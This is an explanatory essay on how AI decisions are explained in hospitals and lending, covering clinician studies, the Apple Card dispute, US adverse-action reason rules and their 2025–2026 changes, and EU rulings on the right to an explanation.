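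One study measured the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The improvement from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further gain from the heatmap was not.

Another of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians about Grad-CAM heatmaps and found high ratings for trust and clarity. The survey can't show whether the trust was deserved. Clinicians would presumably be worse off if they trusted Jabbour's biased models more.

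A third study randomly assigned 118 non-experts to LIME, another attribution method, or counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The counterfactuals scored highest on understanding, trust and satisfaction. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar preference in a scenario study that compared physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, which describe the causes of something and the process behind it. The stand-ins for patients were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. The two results suggest a hospital might reasonably explain the same prediction differently to a doctor and a patient, but they don't show that either explanation would help anyone notice a mistake.

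Responses to explanations also vary within one profession. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had ten sonographers estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. A model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Its explanations compared each image with stored examples, using the type of network Rudin recommends for images. Trust, reliance and performance varied between sonographers, so the group average could hide someone whose estimates got worse because of the explanations. Ten participants are too few to show which sonographers are likely to be affected this way.

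### What clinicians ask for

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians were more interested in how to use an output and what to do next. What the clinicians needed to know depended on their role and the situation. Some learned how a system behaved by experimenting with it, which is roughly what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead of attribution scores.

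Sixteen interviews are too few to establish what clinicians in general want, but other small studies also found that needs differ between jobs. In *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment*, the two neurologists wanted three to five key facts, and the four radiologists preferred text because they already write reports.

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* cites evidence that telling clinicians what to do biases their decisions more than giving them descriptive evidence. The tool's developers therefore showed predicted outcomes and did not recommend a treatment. A screen that says "start antibiotics" gives clinicians the guidance they ask for, but when the model is wrong, it would probably do more harm than a screen that shows a probability.

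The clinician may then be held responsible for the error. Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*. They write that physicians are, and feel, legally responsible for what happens to their patients, and that they shield patients from harmful AI outputs. The Dutch clinicians left much of the work of trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. Jabbour's results suggest that this arrangement is unfair as well as unsafe, because an explanation can give clinicians a formal opportunity to catch a fault without making them likely to catch it.

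### When an explanation is worth checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit, a theory that fits many of these results. In five studies, explanations reduced over-reliance when tasks were difficult, especially if they made the AI's mistake easier to see. People also relied less on wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money. By this account, an explanation helps if checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem alone.

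An annotation on a brain scan passes this test. The tissue map at Moorfields might too, though nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment with it. Jabbour's heatmaps are a harder case for the theory, because their designers thought they had made the mistake easy to see. Perhaps it was easy to see only for people who already knew that a network can learn to diagnose pneumonia from a patient's age.

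Explanations have helped mainly when the advice was right and the reader could confirm it in the patient's own data. Heatmaps did not reliably change the neurosurgeons' accuracy or the damage from Jabbour's biased models. In the skin study, physicians did worse with explanations than with the prediction alone. None of these experiments followed real patients, and most used images, so they provide little evidence on whether a SHAP chart next to a sepsis score would help.

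A hospital buying a system with built-in explanations should ask how well clinicians using those explanations performed when the model was wrong. Satisfaction ratings and clinicians' accuracy when the model was right don't measure this. The Hospitalist reports that Jabbour wants researchers to identify biased models through careful validation before anyone uses them, which would leave fewer faults for clinicians to catch.

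## Apple Card and the reasons lenders must give in the United States

The disclosure rules for American hospital software don't entitle a patient to learn why a model gave her a particular score. Credit applicants have had a similar right since 1976, when Congress required lenders to state their specific reasons for refusing someone. The 2019 Apple Card dispute showed a gap in that right, which didn't cover the women whose cases started the dispute because they had been approved.

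### Twenty times the limit

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman set the credit policy and made the lending decisions, though the card was advertised as "created by Apple, not a bank". People applied on their iPhones and could start using the card within minutes.

On 7 November the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson began complaining on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and her credit score was higher than his, according to DP Tribune's *New York’s Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn’t violate*. A customer service agent could not explain the algorithm or the difference in limits. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* reproduces a reply from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who wrote that he had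 received ten times his wife's limit and that it was hard to "get to a human for a correction".

Within days Goldman reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months to appeal. These changes helped the two women but left unclear why the limits had differed and whether other women had the same problem.

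### What the New York regulator found

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether Goldman had discriminated against women. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a review of several thousand pages of records, interviews with applicants who had complained, and an analysis of data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints.

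Investigators looked for disparate treatment, which means intentionally using sex or another prohibited characteristic in a decision, and disparate impact, which means applying a policy that looks neutral but produces unequal outcomes for a protected group. To test for disparate impact, the Department used regression, a statistical method that can estimate whether sex is associated with an outcome among people who are alike in other respects. The Department found no evidence of either kind of discrimination. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

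Goldman also explained its decision to each person who had complained to the Department, citing factors such as credit score, debt, income and missed payments. Lenders assess each applicant's own record, but many of these people believed that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same terms. The spouses' records often differed. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one.

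The report doesn't give the regression's coefficients or the average limits for men and women, or explain how staff determined each applicant's sex. Outsiders therefore can't check how small a difference the analysis could have detected. The conclusion also applies only to people with equivalent credit records, so women could still have received lower limits on average because their records were shorter or thinner.

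The Department did criticise how Goldman had treated its customers. The bank had seemed unprepared for its complex model to surprise people, and internal launch deadlines had made this worse. Since Goldman could explain the decisions when a regulator asked, the Department thought the bank could have spared customers some confusion. The model may have been opaque mainly to the people it scored and the staff who answered their calls.

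### What a refusal letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, marital status, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out how lenders must comply. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) summarises their duty to give reasons.

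A lender must give reasons when it takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, making its terms worse, and turning down a request for a higher limit. It has to give the reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)" for the decision. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards.

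The reasons must also describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see how those factors relate to repaying a loan. The official commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can apparently comply without telling her whether her car was too old or too new.

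A separate law requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for a refusal, because the lender may have refused someone for a reason unrelated to the score.

Congress and the courts have given several purposes for the duty to give reasons. A lender that knows it must explain its decision is less free to discriminate. An applicant who learns the reasons can correct a mistake in her file or try to improve her credit.

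A woman whom Goldman approved with a low limit had no right to an explanation of the amount, because the Department read the law as requiring one only for denials. If she then asked for a higher limit and the bank refused, it would normally have to explain why. Under the six-month rule, though, the explanation might have been only that her account was too new.

### Computing reasons from a scorecard

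Even when a lender's formula is simple, someone has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. Suppose a scorecard adds up points for three attributes: A for payment record, B for length of credit history, and C for the number of recent credit applications. The lender requires 70 points, and this applicant has 63:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
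| Average approved applicant | 38 | 14 | 29 | 81 |
| This applicant | 25 | 10 | 28 | 63 |
| Points below the maximum | 15 | 20 | 2 | 37 |
| Points below the approved average | 13 | 4 | 1 | 18 |

The main reason for the refusal is B, her short credit history, if her points are compared with the maximum (she lost 20), but A, her payment record, if they are compared with the average approved applicant's (she was 13 behind). Both calculations are correct and use the same score and formula. In an additive score like this one, the differences from the average are also the attributes' Shapley values, apart from the sign.

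The average seems the better baseline for explaining why the lender refused this applicant and accepted others. Approved applicants average only 14 of the 30 points for B, so a short history didn't usually prevent approval. A CFPB sample letter fits this approach, as it introduces the reasons as those for which "you did not score well compared with other applicants".

That wording does not specify which other applicants the lender means. Suppose the averages for all applicants, including those the lender refused, were 27 points for A, 13 for B and 28 for C. The applicant would then be 2 points behind on A and 3 behind on B, which would put B first again.

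She can't learn from any of these rankings what would get her approved. She needs seven more points and could gain them from either A or B, but C could add only two. Since June 2020, Goldman and Apple have offered some refused applicants more guidance on getting approved, through a programme called Path to Apple Card. Applicants receive steps to complete, such as paying on time and reducing their debts, and Goldman approves those who succeed. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and Goldman had approved nearly 5,000 of them.

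### What an opaque model adds

Unlike a scorecard, an opaque model doesn't have a separate row of points for each attribute, so the lender needs a method for dividing the score among the inputs, in addition to a baseline. The choice of method can change the reasons listed in the letter.

Suppose an opaque model also gives an applicant 60 points where she needs 70. The lender reruns the model with her debt, her time in her job and her number of recent inquiries set to the values of a typical approved applicant:

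| Changed to typical value | New score |
|---|---|
| Debt | 62 |
| Time in job | 61 |
| Inquiries | 64 |
| Debt and inquiries | 66 |
| Debt and time in job | 75 |

If the lender changes one fact at a time, the two leading reasons are inquiries (4 points) and debt (2 points). An applicant who fixes both still scores only 66 and is refused again. Her main problem is the combination of high debt and a new job, which lowers her score far more than either does alone. If fixing the inquiries always adds 4 points, Shapley values give debt 8 points, time in job 7 and inquiries 4. A letter based on these values would name the two facts that matter most together, but it wouldn't mention their combined effect.

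Real credit models can have far more inputs, so how they are grouped also matters. If 30 variables about late payments each take one point off a score and one variable about income takes off five, income ranks first when the variables are listed separately. When the late-payment variables are combined, they take off 30 points and rank first.

The CFPB's 2022 circular stated that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so the lender has to be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Rudin raised much the same objection and concluded that lenders should use interpretable models. The CFPB did not go that far, and a lender could keep an opaque model if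 it could show that the reasons it gave were accurate.

A second circular, in September 2023, concerned the standard checklists lenders use for refusal letters. According to ICBA's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), a lender can't tick an item on the CFPB's sample form if it doesn't reflect the actual reason. The circular also ruled out reasons that are too broad or vague, in a passage that Compliance Alliance reprinted. This matters most for lenders that use unusual data, because an old checklist may have no item that describes it. Goldman briefly let some applicants with little or no credit history submit their record of Apple purchases, but ended the experiment after finding that the data didn't make its decisions more accurate.

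### Lenders that had not checked their reasons

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes federal examinations of car-loan companies that used machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand input variables. The companies had not validated that their procedures for selecting the reasons they gave produced accurate results. Examiners told them to test these procedures, and the companies later reported on their efforts.

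This is evidence of missing checks, but the examiners don't report how many letters gave a wrong reason. They also don't name the companies or the explanation methods, or say how many lenders were involved. There are still grounds for concern, because Krishna and colleagues found that common explanation methods often disagree about loan applicants.

A lender could test the reasons it gives by changing the stated factors for a sample of refused applicants, rerunning the model, and comparing the effect with that of changing other factors. It would have to change factors together as well as one at a time, or it would miss cases like the one with high debt and a new job. The test would show whether the stated reasons match the factors that drove the model's decisions, but not whether the model treats people fairly.

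### An explained decision can still be unfair

Hansson's complaint raised two questions: why his wife's limit was so low, and whether Goldman treated women worse than men. A list of the factors behind her limit would have answered the first. Answering the second required data on many applicants, because the reasons a lender gives one woman can all be accurate even if it applies them more harshly to women than to men.

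In an example from the same CFPB publication, examiners analysed outcomes statistically and found that credit card lenders' decisions and prices were disproportionately unfavourable to Black and Hispanic applicants, and that some of the scoring models contributed to this. They then used automated methods to build alternative models with the same type of algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. Even accurate letters to every refused applicant would not have revealed that such alternatives were available.

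An accurate reason for refusing credit can also reflect a disadvantage that the lender didn't create. The New York State Department of Financial Services notes that payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, don't usually report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often appear in credit reports. Someone who has repaid ten such loans may therefore have none of them on her credit report. A bank that refused her for "insufficient credit experience" would be giving the true reason. The Department stressed that clearing Goldman of unlawful discrimination didn't mean that access to credit was equal.

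Explanations can help expose unfairness. A lender that has to state its reasons may notice that an input stands in for race or sex, and an applicant may recognise an error. But Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can rig an explanation, so a regulator needs to examine the decisions themselves.

### The rules since 2025

Neither circular is in force. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both, along with dozens of other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice (2025). It gave the same general reasons for all of them: it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back enforcement, and nobody had a strong claim to rely on guidance that was generally non-binding. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

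The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the withdrawal didn't change. Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, whatever model they use. They no longer have the CFPB's official statement of how the duty applies to opaque models, and federal examiners are probably less likely to ask whether their reasons are right.

The rules on fairness have changed more. In April 2026 the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) lists three main changes: the rule no longer treats disparate impact as a form of discrimination, narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The list does not include the duty to give reasons. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes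 Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the about 64,500 comments opposed it.

The change matters for opaque models because discrimination can easily occur without their developers intending it. Berry notes in *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* that the rule protects lenders from penalties for unintentional discrimination, including by algorithms and credit models. If a model like Goldman's unintentionally disadvantaged women, the amended regulation would no longer treat that as a violation. The federal amendment doesn't change New York's own law against discrimination in lending.

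Two groups of organisations have sued over the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others filed in Washington in May 2026 but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Written arguments there will continue until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the statute itself covers disparate impact, so the CFPB can't remove it. The CFPB says the statute's text doesn't authorise such claims, and in November it asked the Washington judge to uphold the rule.

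A victory for the plaintiffs might not help people whom lenders turn down before the ruling. The statute protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that this protection could block many claims about decisions made while the amended rule was in force, although what courts will accept as good faith is uncertain.

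## A refused phone contract in Austria and the European right to an explanation

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as unlikely to pay. American lenders have to name their principal reasons for a refusal, but she sought an explanation under European data protection law. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in February 2025 on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

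The judgment, *CK contre Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (CJEU, 2025), identifies her only as CK. The credit check came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind its assessment. D&B appealed, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from telling her more. In October 2019 a federal court found that D&B had broken the law, because what it had told CK did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score.

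D&B still told her nothing new. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city replied that D&B had already done enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to hand over. The expert listed:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
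- the value CK had received on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to supply the scores of other people assessed by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's assessment, so that CK could check the information. She had good reason to check it, because the score D&B had sent her showed very good creditworthiness, yet the phone company had refused her as someone who could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw several signs that D&B's account was untrue.

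### Articles 15 and 22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of an online credit application is one of the regulation's examples.

The right has three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

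Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who asks is entitled to know that an automated decision has taken place, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's consequences.

Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. After the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, many commentators claimed that it would force companies to explain every algorithmic decision. Sceptics replied that the regulation mentions an explanation of a decision only in recital 71, a part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty by itself. On their reading, the articles created a more limited right to be informed, which a company could satisfy by describing its system in general terms without explaining why it had refused a particular person.

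Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, disagreed with both camps. They wrote that no single provision is labelled a "right to explanation", but that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is one. They wanted courts to interpret this right flexibly, according to what the information is for.

CK might learn from a general description that D&B considers age, address and payment history. But she would need information about her own data to know whether to object that the address was wrong or that the bills belonged to someone else.

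### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

Credit agencies also argued that they don't decide anything. An agency supplies a score, and a bank or phone company decides what to do with it. This could leave a customer without an explanation, because the company that refused her didn't know how the score was calculated and the agency could say it hadn't made the decision.

The CJEU (2023) closed much of this gap in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it gave only general information. The Court ruled that a scoring company itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

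A lender that treats the score as one consideration among many may not draw on it strongly enough to meet the condition, and outsiders can't easily see how much weight a loan officer gives it. In CK's case, the phone company seems to have relied on the assessment completely.

### What the Court required in CK's case

In February 2025 the Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it produced for them. The Court relied mainly on the purpose of Article 22. Someone who doesn't know why a company refused her can't effectively express her point of view or contest the refusal.

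The Court also compared translations of "meaningful". In the French and Dutch versions of the regulation, the information must be useful. In the Romanian version, it must be relevant. The German and English words can refer to intelligibility or quality. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to satisfy all of them.

According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

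The judgment would rule out giving a neural network's parameters as an explanation, but not using the network. The words "actually applied" also suggest that the explanation has to be faithful as well as easy to read. The Court did not discuss post-hoc explanation methods or how accurate an approximation has to be. Someone will eventually have to address these questions, because LIME and SHAP can explain the same decision differently.

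If D&B gave the phone company a different profile from the one it showed CK, she is entitled to see the profile the company received, and D&B must explain why the two results differ.

### Trade secrets

The Court did not give CK everything on the expert's list. Other people's scores are their personal data, and the formula may be a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold information for either reason must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much of it the person may see.

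Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that a member state can't decide in advance how to weigh access against secrecy in every case.

An intelligible explanation may be false, and CK had no way to test hers. Under this arrangement, a judge with the formula and other applicants' scores could recalculate her score and check whether people with similar data got similar results. The court or authority would need time and technical help to do this, and the Vienna court needed an expert just to say what it should ask for. The judgment doesn't specify how much a trade secret should count, so authorities in different countries may weigh it differently.

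The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court, here the one in Vienna, to decide the dispute. Other national courts must follow the CJEU's interpretation when the same issue arises. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) sent a circular to the trade body that represents credit agencies to draw its members' attention to the right to information about credit scores. The circular doesn't decide any complaint, so it is not evidence that refused customers now get better explanations.

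### Counterfactual explanations

The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation that tells the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed a similar method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. The three wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again.

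Suppose a phone company uses this formula, with a pass mark of 60:

```
points = 2 * income (in thousands of euros)
         - 5 * number of debts
         + 10 * years at current address
```

An applicant earns €20,000 and has three debts and two years at her address. She gets 40 − 15 + 20 = 45 points, 15 short of the 60 she needs. She would have exactly 60 if she cleared all three debts, earned €7,500 more, or had lived at her address for another year and a half.

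To choose among such changes, the method looks for an altered applicant x' who passes while staying as close as possible to the real applicant x:

```
minimise    L * (f(x') - 60)^2  +  d(x, x')

d(x, x') =  |change in income| / s1
          + |change in debts|  / s2
          + |change in years|  / s3
```

Here f is the model's score. The first term measures the gap between the score and the desired result, and the second measures the distance from the person's actual data. L sets how much the gap counts. The numbers s1, s2 and s3 measure how much each fact typically varies between applicants. Without them, the method would treat a change of one euro and a change of one debt as the same size.

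If income typically varies by €10,000, debts by one and time at an address by four years, the three changes have these distances:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| One and a half more years at the address | 0.375 |
| €7,500 more income | 0.75 |
| No debts | 3 |

The nearest counterfactual is therefore the longer stay. But with L at 0.01, the search would stop at 58.75 points, because closing the rest of the gap would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target. Raising L to 1 brings the score to 59.99. In practice, the software keeps raising L until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target.

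The search only needs to run the model or compute its gradients, so the same method works for a neural network with millions of parameters. Anyone with access to the model can also verify a counterfactual by entering the changed facts and checking the new decision, which is an advantage over attribution scores such as Shapley values. For the patient on both drugs in the two-drug network, a counterfactual would correctly show that stopping either one changes the output.

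A counterfactual also reveals less than a formula, which should appeal to a company with trade secrets. But anyone who knew that this formula was a weighted sum and saw all three changes above could still work out that one debt counts as much as €2,500 of income or six months at an address.

### Many changes would have been enough

The applicant could also reach 60 by clearing one debt and earning €5,000 more, or through many other combinations. Each would be a true explanation, and which one the method gives depends on how it measures distance. If people in her area move often, so that time at an address typically varies by only one year, the longer stay has a distance of 1.5 and the higher income becomes the nearest change, even though she and the formula are the same. The reasons given for refusals in the United States depend on the baseline in much the same way.

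This gives the company some freedom to choose a convenient explanation. If its model relied partly on something embarrassing, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, the company could report the income she would have needed and leave the neighbourhood out. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested giving several different counterfactuals, which would make such omissions harder, but how many are enough remains open. The CJEU did not say which changes a company has to report.

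A single counterfactual also describes only one point. If the model is a weighted sum and earning €7,500 more would be enough, any larger increase would be enough too. But if the score rises and then falls with income, €7,500 more might be enough while €15,000 more is not.

### Changes that nobody can make

A search that treats the inputs as plain numbers can return impossible values. An applicant who earns €20,000, has one debt and has lived at her address for one year also gets 45 points, but clearing her debt brings her only to 50. According to the formula, she would pass with minus two debts. Developers can rule out such values and hold fixed any facts the applicant can't change, such as age or sex.

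Freezing traits such as age rules out explanations like "You would have passed if you were ten years older", which is useless as advice but could be the most important thing to know for someone who wants to contest the decision. The expert in CK's case gave date of birth and sex as examples of the data behind a score. An explanation meant to help people challenge a decision should include such facts, while advice on how to get approved should leave them out, so a company may need to give both.

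Changing one fact can also change another. Our first applicant might earn the extra €7,500 by taking a job in another city. Her income would then add 55 points instead of 40, but her years at the address would fall to zero. Her new total would be 55 − 15 + 0 = 40, lower than before. The explanation was correct about the formula, but it assumed that everything else stayed the same.

### A better score without a lower risk

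Even a change she can make may raise her score without making her more likely to pay. If she borrowed from her sister to clear the three debts and the loan didn't appear in her file, she would gain 60 points and get the contract, although she would owe as much as before. Time at an address may predict payment because people with steady jobs tend to move less often, in which case waiting another eighteen months wouldn't make her more likely to pay.

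The pneumonia data provide a more serious example. If a model were trained on them, an accurate explanation of its prediction could be that the patient's predicted risk of death would have been lower if she had asthma, but no doctor would conclude from this that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous.

Customers may therefore learn to satisfy the formula without becoming safer to lend to. If enough of them do, the company will probably change the formula. A customer who spent a year paying off her debts could then find that the pass mark has changed. The Court referred to what *would have* led to a different result. Such an explanation describes a past decision and, unlike the Path to Apple Card programme, includes no promise about the next one.

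### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including decisions that a person makes with the system's help. An affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

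| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Based solely on automated processing | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system and takes the decision |
| What it must explain | How it actually used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

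Annex III of the Act lists the systems in question, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 excludes the systems in point 2 of the list, which concern critical infrastructure such as electricity and road traffic. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. Article 86 would be more useful to a borrower refused by a loan officer who had looked at an AI score. If an outside agency runs the scoring system, it may again be unclear who counts as the deployer, which is the kind of gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed under the GDPR.

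Strictly speaking, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for systems on the Annex III list as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a later chapter and keeps the Act's general starting date.

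Article 86 probably doesn't help anyone yet, because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. A court could conceivably rely on the Annex III list alone and apply the right already, but applicants would be safer assuming that it starts in December 2027.

Some borrowers may have to wait longer, because under the amended Article 111 the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Article 86 could therefore not apply to a lender that keeps its old model largely unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

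Article 86 does little for hospital patients. Prediction software that counts as a medical device is usually high-risk under Annex I of the Act, which Article 86 doesn't cover. Annex III does include systems for emergency triage, so a patient whom an emergency department gave low priority might have a claim. A patient with a high score from a system like Deep Patient would have to rely on the GDPR, and the hospital could respond that a doctor made the decision. The SCHUFA ruling might help the patient if the doctor had simply followed the score, but that case was about credit, and its reasoning may not apply to hospitals.
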